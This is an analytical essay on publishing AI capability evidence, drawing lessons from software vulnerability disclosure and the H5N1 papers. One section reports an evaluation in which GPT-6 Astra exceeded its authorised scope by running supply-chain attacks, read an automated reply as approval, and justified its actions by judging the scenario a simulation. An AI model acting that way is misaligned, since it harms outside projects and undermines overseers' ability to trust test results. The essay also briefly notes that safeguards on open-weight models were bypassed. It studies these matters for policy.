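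ExploitBench and ExploitGym also give the model the flaw, so they can't support a claim that it finds new ones. A tester can report that ability in aggregate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and some tasks require finding a new one. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium and 39 percent of the Hard, against 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, Elite. These figures don't show attackers which products are weak. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels may not reflect how hard the challenges are for a model, or each category may have too few challenges for a difference of this size to matter. Publishing the number of challenges at each level would help readers judge and would be harmless.

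A tester can also build the target. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a practice company network whose security design had passed a review and which had no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it with their safeguards off. The test partly addresses the objection that AISI had tested Mythos Preview against almost undefended targets, without exposing a real company.

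### Biology

A recipe for a dangerous pathogen may stay dangerous for decades, and biology has no close equivalent of a software patch that would make it safe to publish after a few months. Testers therefore have to report the outcome of a test and leave out the dangerous content.

A lab can report convincing results from an uplift trial without publishing instructions for misuse. In such a trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then count how many in each group complete a task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 60 people succeed with the model and 15 of 60 without it. The model raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 42. To judge that result, readers need to know the size of the groups, how the researchers recruited and assigned people, what help the comparison group had, and what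 the task was in general terms, but they don't need the laboratory protocol.

In 2025 the research organisation Active Site tested whether AI models helped novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reported that, among 153 participants, the models did not significantly affect completion of a core set of tasks.

The count didn't show why the models failed to help. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain only by doing it, in which case better models might not help much either. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one example, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model got both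 right. The 2025 result is therefore much less reassuring about current models than it first appeared. The researchers could publish this finding without saying which fragments were right, but they needed the transcripts to discover it. A trial's published results can safely show uplift, but explaining those results may require evidence that only a few people should see.

Descriptions of methods also become more useful for misuse as models improve. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of how a tool works, to protect their business or prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited details, without internet access. The agents did well on selected functions, though none clearly reproduced the most complex tools, and some may have partly recalled the originals from training.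 AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that this ability could undermine a developer's control over who uses a tool. A lab deciding how much of a method to publish should therefore consider what next year's models could do with it. Publishing a success rate doesn't carry the same risk, because it doesn't reveal how the method works.

### Unreliable behaviour

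Rates of misconduct are the easiest evidence to publish safely. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without giving any failure rate. The same day, AISI published a 32-page report on the cancelled model's predecessor, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). It tested OpenAI's models on difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by accident. The instructions listed the parts of the network a model was allowed to attack. A model that got stuck could cheat with a supply-chain attack, by slipping malicious code into an outside project that the target used.

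Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a full attack in 6.3 percent of runs, compared with 29.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 carried out none in a smaller set of tests. Other AI models simulated the network, the websites and the people who maintained the code, so no real system was at risk.

Souly and colleagues published enough for readers to see how much the test setup affected the model's behaviour. They took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked misconduct from GPT-6 Astra in early testing and added one sentence, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so unclear instructions explain much of the misconduct but not all of it. In those ten scenarios, the model asked permission for a specific action in 82 percent of runs. An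 automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated that as approval.

The 29.2 percent comes from scenarios that testers wrote to provoke this behaviour, with the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block it turned off, so it does not estimate how often GPT-6 Astra misbehaves for ordinary users. However, some runs ended while the model was stuck on an earlier step, such as solving a simulated captcha, so longer runs might have produced more attacks. The model's output also often described the scenario as a possible simulation, and sometimes used that to justify the behaviour. This seemed more common than with the older models, which may explain part of the increase. But these assessments were unreliable. In one case, the model labelled a 64-character code fake after miscounting it as 63 characters.

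Someone planning misuse would learn very little from any of this. The report only outlines the attacks, which use fake accounts and harmless contributions to prepare the way for a malicious one. OpenAI's customers also can't turn off the classifiers. Souly and colleagues printed the full starting instructions for five runs, including the invented network and notes on failed attempts. They chose the five at random, so readers can take them as a fair sample of the test. The excerpts from the model's reasoning are weaker evidence of typical behavior, because researchers picked them by hand.

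### How published tests wear out

The best argument against publishing all this is that the five printed scenarios may end up in later models' training data and spoil the test. AISI can have a model write new scenarios, but any in the same style may still be easy to recognise.

Public hacking benchmarks have quickly become less useful. In May, Mythos Preview's 21 successes out of 41 on ExploitBench put it far ahead of other models. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Readers can't tell how much of that score came from greater skill and how much from practice on similar public problems, and a better model couldn't improve on it. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra still failed most of Irregular's Medium and Hard challenges. Keeping test problems secret would prevent such practice, but a sufficiently capable model would still get full marks.

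Leaked tests do more damage to evidence of reliability than to evidence of capability. A model that builds a working exploit can build that exploit, however it learned to, but a model that recognises a test of honesty can pass by behaving well only during that test. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated its system card to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Leaks are less of a problem for a lab that withholds a model because it misbehaves, since the lab is reporting failures and a leaked test would probably have made them rarer.

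Testers can limit the loss by publishing a random sample of tasks, keeping the rest private, and reporting a score for each part. If a later model does much better on the published tasks than on the private ones, readers should suspect that it was trained on them. This is simpler than publishing questions with hashed answers, and it still shows readers what the test looks like.

### What 198 reviews say about thousands of flaws

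Labs can also make a claim much stronger with harmless facts about how they chose their evidence. The 198 reviewed reports behind the April estimate of thousands of serious flaws are a good example. Contractors had agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating on about 176 of them, or 89 percent. If Anthropic had drawn the 198 at random from all its findings, the usual 95 percent interval for the rate of agreement would be:

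0.89 ± 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11 / 198) ≈ 0.89 ± 0.044

The interval is roughly 85 to 93 percent, which is precise enough for most purposes. But the formula assumes that every finding was equally likely to be reviewed. Reviewers saw the most severe findings first, so the interval doesn't apply to the rest.

The selection could have raised or lowered the agreement rate. The worst flaws may have the clearest effects, which would make reviewers more likely to agree with the model's ratings of them. But if the model exaggerates, its highest ratings will include many of its exaggerations, and reviewers would agree more often with the rest.

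Suppose, for illustration, that there were 5,000 findings in total. Without assumptions about the 4,802 that nobody had reviewed, the agreement rate for the whole set could be anywhere from under 4 percent to over 99 percent. A reader can narrow that range only by assuming that the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones, and Carlini and colleagues made their estimate conditional on that assumption.

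Later evidence suggests that the assumption was too generous. In the May review, outside firms checked findings that the model had rated high or critical, and they gave 62.4 percent of them one of those two ratings. The firms therefore agreed exactly with at most 62.4 percent of the model's ratings, far below the April interval's lower bound of 85 percent.

"Thousands" was still a fairly safe claim because it is so imprecise. If the model had rated 5,000 findings as serious, 2,000 would be serious even if only 40 percent of the ratings were correct. At the May rate, about 3,100 would be. The April evidence made it reasonable to believe that Mythos Preview had found many serious flaws, but not that 89 percent of its unreviewed ratings were correct.

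Anthropic could have strengthened the April claim without naming any products. It could have published the totals by severity that critics wanted, along with the number reviewed at each level, to show how lopsided the sample was. It could also have said how many projects the 198 reviewed reports came from. If many described similar flaws in the same few programs, the 198 might provide only as much information as about 50 independent reports, and even with random selection the interval would widen to about 80 to 98 percent.

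Carlini and colleagues added that 98 percent of the ratings were within one level of the reviewers', so of the 22 or so disagreements, about 18 were by one level and four by more. The direction of the disagreements matters too. If the reviewers mostly lowered the model's ratings, those ratings tend to be too high. If they raised as many as they lowered, the errors largely cancel out and the totals are about right. Readers would also want to know whether the reviewers saw the model's rating before choosing their own, since people tend to drift towards a number they have seen. McCaslin and colleagues ask labs for similar information about human markers.

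The most useful addition would have been a random sample. Anthropic could have kept sending the worst flaws to reviewers first and also had them check 100 others, chosen at random from everything the model had reported. If agreement had been 89 percent, the confidence interval would have been about 83 to 95 percent. That is slightly wider than the interval for the 198 reports, but it would have applied to the thousands of findings that nobody had checked.

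## What keeping details back has achieved in software security

When Anthropic withheld the details of unpatched flaws, it followed a custom that security researchers have argued about for more than thirty years. During that time, people have measured how fast companies fix flaws, how attackers respond to publication and how long undisclosed flaws stay secret. Labs that withhold capability evidence can learn from those measurements, although a model's ability to find flaws differs from a flaw in important ways.

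### From secrecy to deadlines

Until the early 1990s, people who found a software flaw mostly reported it privately to the vendor (the company that made the software) or to CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US government funded after a worm spread across the internet in 1988. CERT normally kept the flaw secret until a patch existed. Vendors could take as long as they liked to fix a flaw because their customers didn't know about it, and some flaws went unfixed for years.

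Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which meant immediately publishing everything they knew about a flaw. Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in 1993, carried descriptions of flaws and often working exploits. Customers could protect themselves and vendors had to hurry, but attackers could read the list too. In June 2001 the security firm eEye described a flaw in Microsoft's web server on the day Microsoft released the patch. A month later the Code Red worm used the flaw to infect about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. That October Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked full disclosure in his essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. But slow updating was at least as much to blame for the infections as disclosure, since the computers' owners had a month to install the patch.

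Coordinated vulnerability disclosure was the compromise, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes later, with a deadline to stop the vendor from delaying forever. CERT adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. The best-known deadline today is the 90 days that Google Project Zero gives vendors. The team, founded in 2014, looks for zero-day vulnerabilities in products made by Google and others.

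Google Project Zero (2019) explains that the team gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix. If the vendor misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, though it may allow 14 more days when a patch is nearly ready. Vendors get only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

Before the deadline existed, Project Zero's researchers had let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. After the deadline took effect, one vendor's response time fell by 40 percent over seven years. By July 2025 the team had recorded 2,131 flaws under this rule and published only 95 of them without a patch. The threat to publish seems to have changed how vendors behaved, even though the team rarely carried it out. But these figures come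 from Project Zero's assessment of its own policy, and vendors may have improved for other reasons.

### Faster patches and more attacks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues combined records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to study when vendors release patches. They found that disclosing a flaw publicly made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

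Suppose, for example, that a vendor has a 2 percent chance of releasing a patch on any day while a flaw is secret and a 5 percent chance once it is public. Half of such vendors would patch within about 34 days if the flaw stayed secret, and within about 14 days if it were public. The flaws that people publish early may differ from those they keep secret, which could explain some of the difference in patching speed, but Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of data.

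Attackers respond to publication too. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, then at the security company Symantec, used data from 11 million computers running its software to find when attacks first appeared. They matched records of downloaded files with later reports identifying those files as attacks. This revealed 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and most hit few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks using a given flaw grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

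This is the strongest statistical support for keeping details back, but it applies to an unusual group of flaws. Someone had already found all 18 useful enough to attack with, so the average published flaw probably attracts much less interest. The growth in attacks also overstates the growth in harm, because many users had patched by the time most attackers arrived. Earlier publication would also have helped the people whom attackers had been targeting for ten months.

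Disclosure deadlines are meant to produce the faster patches that Arora and colleagues found without the surge in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found. A vendor hurries because publication is coming, and if it releases the patch early enough, attackers learn the details only after most users have the fix.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The value of secrecy also depends on whether anyone else will find the flaw. If nobody will, publication helps only attackers, but if rediscovery is common, some attackers may already know about the flaw while users don't.

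Two studies in 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often other people find the same software flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, compared public records with more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Other people had found and disclosed under 1 percent of the flaws in a typical stockpile within 90 days, and about 5.7 percent within a year. An exploit and the flaw behind it survived for 6.9 years on average.

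*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the encryption library OpenSSL and the phone operating system Android. It estimated that a second person independently reported 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year. For Android, the figure was about 20 percent within 90 days.

Much of the gap arises because the two studies could observe different groups of people. RAND counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so it missed any attacker who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted reports to software makers that often pay for them, and those payments draw many people with similar tools to the same code. Neither study could measure how often two secretive attackers know about the same flaw, which is what a defender would most like to know.

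Even the lower rate matters when the number of flaws is large. In early November 2026, about 4,460 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had no known patch. If all were real and stayed unpatched for a year, others would find and disclose about 250 of them at RAND's rate, and between 670 and 890 at the rate of Herr and colleagues. Both rates date from when people did most of the searching. If many groups now run similar models over the same popular programs, they will probably find the same flaws more often, and a long embargo will protect users less than it did in 2017.

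### What an announcement gives away

A lab that announces a capability but withholds the details relies on experts not working them out. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky relied on this in 2008, and the details he withheld stayed secret for 13 days.

Kaminsky had found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could exploit the flaw to send people to a fake site even when they typed the right name. It was in the design of DNS, so many vendors' products had it. A small group of experts met at Microsoft in March to plan a response, and the vendors released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky announced that the flaw was serious, promised the details at a conference on 6 August, and asked other experts not to speculate publicly until then.

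Some of them doubted that he had found anything new. One was Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano, who vouched for the discovery after Kaminsky explained it to him by phone. On 21 July another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a guess about how the attack worked. He had no inside information, but his guess was close. Matasano had written a full explanation to publish once the secret was out, and posted it by mistake the same day. The firm soon took the post down, but other people had copied it, and working attack code was public within two days.

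The attempt was still worthwhile. The vendors had kept the flaw secret for more than three months while they wrote patches. Kaminsky ran a web page where people could test their DNS servers, and the share that failed fell from 86 percent in the first days after the announcement to 52 percent about two weeks later. Keeping the whole flaw secret had worked much better than announcing it and withholding the details. After the announcement, experts knew which system had the flaw and that it was serious, and they could examine what the patches changed.

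The case also shows a risk of relying on a trusted reviewer to settle doubts. Kaminsky needed people like Ptacek to believe him, so he briefed more of them, and the full details leaked through a firm that had vouched for him.

#### Reporting that a flaw exists

Google's Project Zero now routinely announces flaws without publishing any technical details. Willis (2025), who works on the team, introduced the practice in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days end. In November 2026 the team was still adding entries to its *Reporting Transparency* page, such as one for a flaw in Apple's "Image Frameworks" reported on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

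The main purpose is to speed up fixes that must pass through several companies. A chip maker may write a patch that a phone maker then has to build into its own update, and the phone maker can't ask for a patch it hasn't heard of. The public can also see how long each fix takes.

Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Attackers already assume that a large product has undiscovered flaws, so they learn little from hearing that Apple's image software has one more. The DNS announcement revealed more because it concerned a surprising flaw in a fairly small system that many experts knew well. Filippo Valsorda made the same kind of inference as Dullien in his guess about the encryption weaknesses of December 2026, since the NSA's list of algorithms had narrowed the search.

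#### What attackers learn from a patch

Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw even if nobody describes it, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Google Project Zero has seen attackers "quickly establish the full details" this way, and considers a public source code patch usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw. It sees little benefit in keeping the details secret for long after a patch, because attackers will do the analysis anyway, while most defenders lack the resources to.

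AI models have made that analysis much cheaper. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) at the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. They gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six versions of the browser, the model turned these fixes into exploits that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief*, also from Epoch AI (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

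Withholding a written description for a month after the fix appears in public code therefore protects users much less than it used to. Users would gain more if developers delivered the fix sooner after publishing it.

### How long an AI capability stays exclusive

A lab gains time by withholding details only while nobody else has the same capability. Other researchers matched Google's secret quantum circuits in about two months. Language models have usually stayed exclusive somewhat longer, though how long depends on which ability one measures and who else is allowed to use it.

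#### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld its largest version. In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained. They put the computing cost at about $50,000 and reported scores close to OpenAI's. OpenAI had described the design in its paper, so the students mainly had to assemble similar training data and find the computing power.

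The researchers who replicated GPT-2 wanted to show that partial publication was futile, because a malicious group could do what they had done. One of them, Gokaslan, was interviewed for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) and contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay for software flaws, which is often around one month. The replication shows that secrecy couldn't have kept GPT-2 exclusive for long. It is weaker evidence that criminals could have replicated the model, since they may have had less skill, less money and no university support.

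OpenAI also depended on the restraint of other researchers. A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a similar model that wrote fake news so that people could study how to detect it. The team published the code but at first gave the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email. Some months later, it released them to everyone. Shevlane devotes much of his account of GPT-2 to this coordination problem, including an undergraduate's earlier attempt to reproduce the model and the free computing power offered to people who tried. A lab can delay the spread of its own model, but only until the least cautious group able to build a similar one publishes it.

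#### AISLE's test of small models

The security company AISLE argued in April 2026 that much of what Claude Mythos Preview could do was never exclusive to it. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, describes how the company gave Anthropic's published examples to small, cheap models. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, and critics of Anthropic quickly repeated this result, but AISLE's test setup made the task much easier than the one Mythos Preview had completed.

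AISLE gave each model the one function that contained the flaw, explained what the function did and where its input came from, and asked for an assessment. The models didn't have to search the operating system's many thousands of other functions. AISLE also acknowledged that its prompts often included hints, such as advice to consider "wraparound behavior", as a commenter pointed out in a forum thread about the post (started by evelinag, 2026). Wraparound, where a number grows too large and starts again from the bottom of its range, is central to the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Even so, only one of the eight models identified the whole flaw, and one described the code as robust.

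After a reader objected, AISLE gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the patched one, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code. Three models reported a flaw in every run, so their success on the original test was no evidence that they could tell flawed code from sound code. Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run.

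Those figures show how much it helped to point the model at the relevant function. Suppose one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions. It would report about 670 false flaws for each real one. The true number would be lower, because ordinary code probably causes fewer false alarms than a function somebody has just repaired, but anyone using the model would still need a good way to separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

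Fort replies that a well-built system does the sorting and pointing itself, and that Anthropic's own procedure also directed the model to particular files. His point is fair, and AISLE has better evidence for it than the eight small models. Since mid-2025 its system, using models from several companies, had found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL. AISLE sells a competing product, but the maintainers who accepted its reports had no reason to favor it. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*, the security engineer Niels Provos also replicated some of the Mythos findings by combining Anthropic's older public models with software that managed their work.

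So in April 2026 skilled teams could already use public models to find serious flaws, but not necessarily to build exploits. AISLE told the small models about a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome in its FreeBSD attack. None found the same way round it, though several suggested other ways, which AISLE didn't test. Fort accepts that this creative step in building an exploit is where "Mythos-class capability genuinely separates".

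#### Rival and open models

Other companies' models caught up at building exploits within months. AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was outperforming Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

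Users run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 on their own machines and can remove its safeguards, so nobody can restrict it or watch how it is used the way a rival company can with its own model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that GLM-5.3's maker, Z.ai, would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls.

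On 29 September Anthropic acknowledged that its head start was over. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making a free competitor look reckless, but admitting that the competitor had caught up didn't serve that interest.

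Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail in hacking:

- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from February on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model from the previous November.
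- CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.
- The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports an estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research, based on how long human experts need for the tasks a model can complete.
- Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated in October that GLM-5.3 stood where the best closed models had been six to seven months before. They used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

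The estimates agree fairly well, considering that the groups used different tests. They may be too low if open-weight developers train for well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, found that public benchmarks understate the overall gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But AISI designed its own tests and still found a short lag. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its results would make them look further behind than they are.

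A more recent comparison suggests the lag has held even after the jump in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi's weights became public in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

All these lags are measured from one release to the next. A model that a lab keeps entirely to itself can stay ahead for longer, because competitors can't study its output or use it to train their own models. Outsiders can't measure that lead, since they don't know when the lab first had the capability.

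#### What the head start was worth

By June, Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter carried by Lawfare, thought progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Mythos moot (Uren 2026). He was responding to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, and his reading was that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such capabilities away from criminals. He was right about the long run, but a delay of about five months is still useful if defenders can finish their work in that time.

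Five months should be enough to deal with any one flaw. Project Zero normally allows 90 days for a fix and at most 30 more for users to install it, four months in all. The difficulty is the number of flaws. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, counting only the patches it knew of, and GLM-5.3 had been publicly available for weeks. Anthropic found and reported many of those flaws late in the period, so their maintainers had less than five months to fix them.

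Attackers may already be taking advantage. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) discussed "Black October", a run of critical flaws disclosed that month in widely used products, including the software development platform GitLab. Lambert, who has generally favoured open models, took seriously the idea that the risks were starting to materialise. But a rise in disclosed flaws can also mean that defenders are finding more of them, and his best guess was that more people and money were going into patching. He also warned against reading much into thefts from cryptocurrency firms, which were common long before these models existed.

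To judge what the delay achieved, someone would need to compare attacks on software whose makers had early access to Mythos Preview with attacks on similar software whose makers didn't. Even that comparison would be rough, because Anthropic chose its partners for their importance.

### A capability has no patch

OpenAI called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics used arguments from the same field. Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides were too quick to apply ideas from software security to AI. They argue that publication improves security only when defenders can use the information to build a fix, the fix works, and people can adopt it easily.

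Flawed software usually has an owner who can often write a patch within weeks. Usually the patch removes the flaw completely and computers install it automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives less protection than it seems to.

Outside software, fixes are often much harder. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to an office building could work out the master key to every door. Nobody could update the world's locks remotely, and locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible for publishing what a computer security researcher would have considered a normal finding. Many uses of AI are harder still to defend against because they exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. No patch could stop people recognising each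 other by voice, which they do for good reason.

They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They deliberately leave out other benefits of openness, including letting outsiders hold labs to account, which is the main reason to publish capability evidence.

Coordinated disclosure works for the flaws Mythos Preview finds, because each has an owner who can fix it. It doesn't work for the model's ability to find flaws, which, like a cloned voice, can't be patched. Anthropic had no single maintainer to notify, because the capability threatened nearly all software at once, including software in old medical and industrial equipment that may never be updated. A 90-day deadline makes sense for a flaw because it gives someone time to remove the danger. After a model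 has been withheld for 90 days, defenders may have patched thousands of flaws, but the model can still look for more.

How much a disclosure helps also depends on who reads it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that it most helps people who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves. A new scientific insight helps other strong researchers, code helps people with less skill, and a model's weights help people who couldn't afford to train a model themselves.

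They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish anyway. If every researcher reasons this way, they push each other to publish sooner. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The six-month lag of open-weight models results partly from such decisions, so a lab can't treat it as fixed when deciding whether its own restraint matters.

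The comparison with software works best for a model withheld because it is unreliable. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, a key remedy is to fix the technology, and researchers can delay publication until they have done so. OpenAI could retrain GPT-6.1 Astra or shut it down, much as a vendor can repair its product. But a vendor asks for secrecy because its customers are already running the flawed program. OpenAI had no customers running GPT-6.1 Astra, so that reason didn't apply.

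## What biology learned from publishing with details removed

Unlike software researchers, biologists who learn how a pathogen could become more dangerous can't wait for a patch before they publish. Some have therefore tried to publish the finding and leave out the dangerous details, much as an AI lab may describe what a withheld model can do without explaining how. The best-known attempt, involving two influenza papers in 2011 and 2012, failed within four months.

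### The H5N1 papers

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, such as altering bacteria to produce a medicine. The disputed experiments make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to find out whether the same changes could arise naturally.

H5N1, often called bird flu, began infecting people in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. That is a death rate of 59 percent, though doctors may have missed mild cases. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily between people, and governments wanted the answer to help them decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

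Two teams with American government funding set out to answer the question, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka's virus didn't kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's virus worried people more. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

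The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers before publication. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods or the mutations. Its members called this recommendation unprecedented for the life sciences in an explanation reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the experiments had given the world a valuable warning, but that the details could help someone build a similar virus. The government passed on the recommendation in December 2011 and promised to create a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the omitted details.

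The researchers disagreed but cooperated. Fouchier's team had already sent *Science* a revised version when the news broke, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In January leading flu researchers also agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

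The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva in February 2012, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. They preferred full publication, after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had made some scientific clarifications. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

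### Why the board changed its mind

According to *Nature*, a post on the blog Avian Flu Diary, Fouchier told a conference in September 2011 about a virus that was both virulent and easily transmissible among ferrets. By the following March, after hearing the researchers' clarifications, most of the board had concluded that neither paper appeared to describe a virus that was highly lethal and also spread through the air.

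The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's virus seemed as harmful as the natural strain it came from. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both readings. Eighteen experts with the full text and the authors in the room couldn't agree on what the experiment had produced, so readers of a redacted paper would have had little chance of working it out.

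The board had also learned that the arrangement it requested in December wasn't possible. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that officials first led members to expect a system for sharing the details with selected people, then told them that legal and security obstacles ruled it out. That left the board to recommend either full publication or none. After the vote, one member said the board would have preferred redaction if it had been feasible, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence that full publication was safe than it first appears.

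### Why nobody could share the details selectively

Everyone agreed that the details should go to people with a legitimate need for them, but nobody had decided who those people were. Participants at the WHO meeting listed what was missing: criteria for access, an organisation to apply them, a secure way to send the material and a way to keep it confidential afterwards. The likely recipients were health officials and flu researchers in many countries. Building such a system would have required international agreement on security and liability while two finished papers waited to be published.

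Export-control law made the problem worse. The United States and the Netherlands restrict the transfer of equipment and information that could be used in weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only if researchers share the results openly. By agreeing to leave details out, the two teams lost the exemption and could no longer freely discuss the work with colleagues abroad, even those with good reason to see it. The government had to obtain special export licences before foreign experts at the March meeting could read the manuscripts, and the experts had to hand back their paper copies.

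After the board cleared Fouchier's paper, the Dutch government still required an export licence. He held back the revised manuscript from *Science* until the government granted the licence in April.

The results were also no longer secret when the government asked for details to be removed. Fouchier had described his result at the conference three months earlier, and journal staff and reviewers had read the manuscripts. Redaction would have delayed a less skilled person more than a flu laboratory, because neither team had used new methods and participants at the WHO meeting thought knowledgeable scientists could easily work out the missing details.

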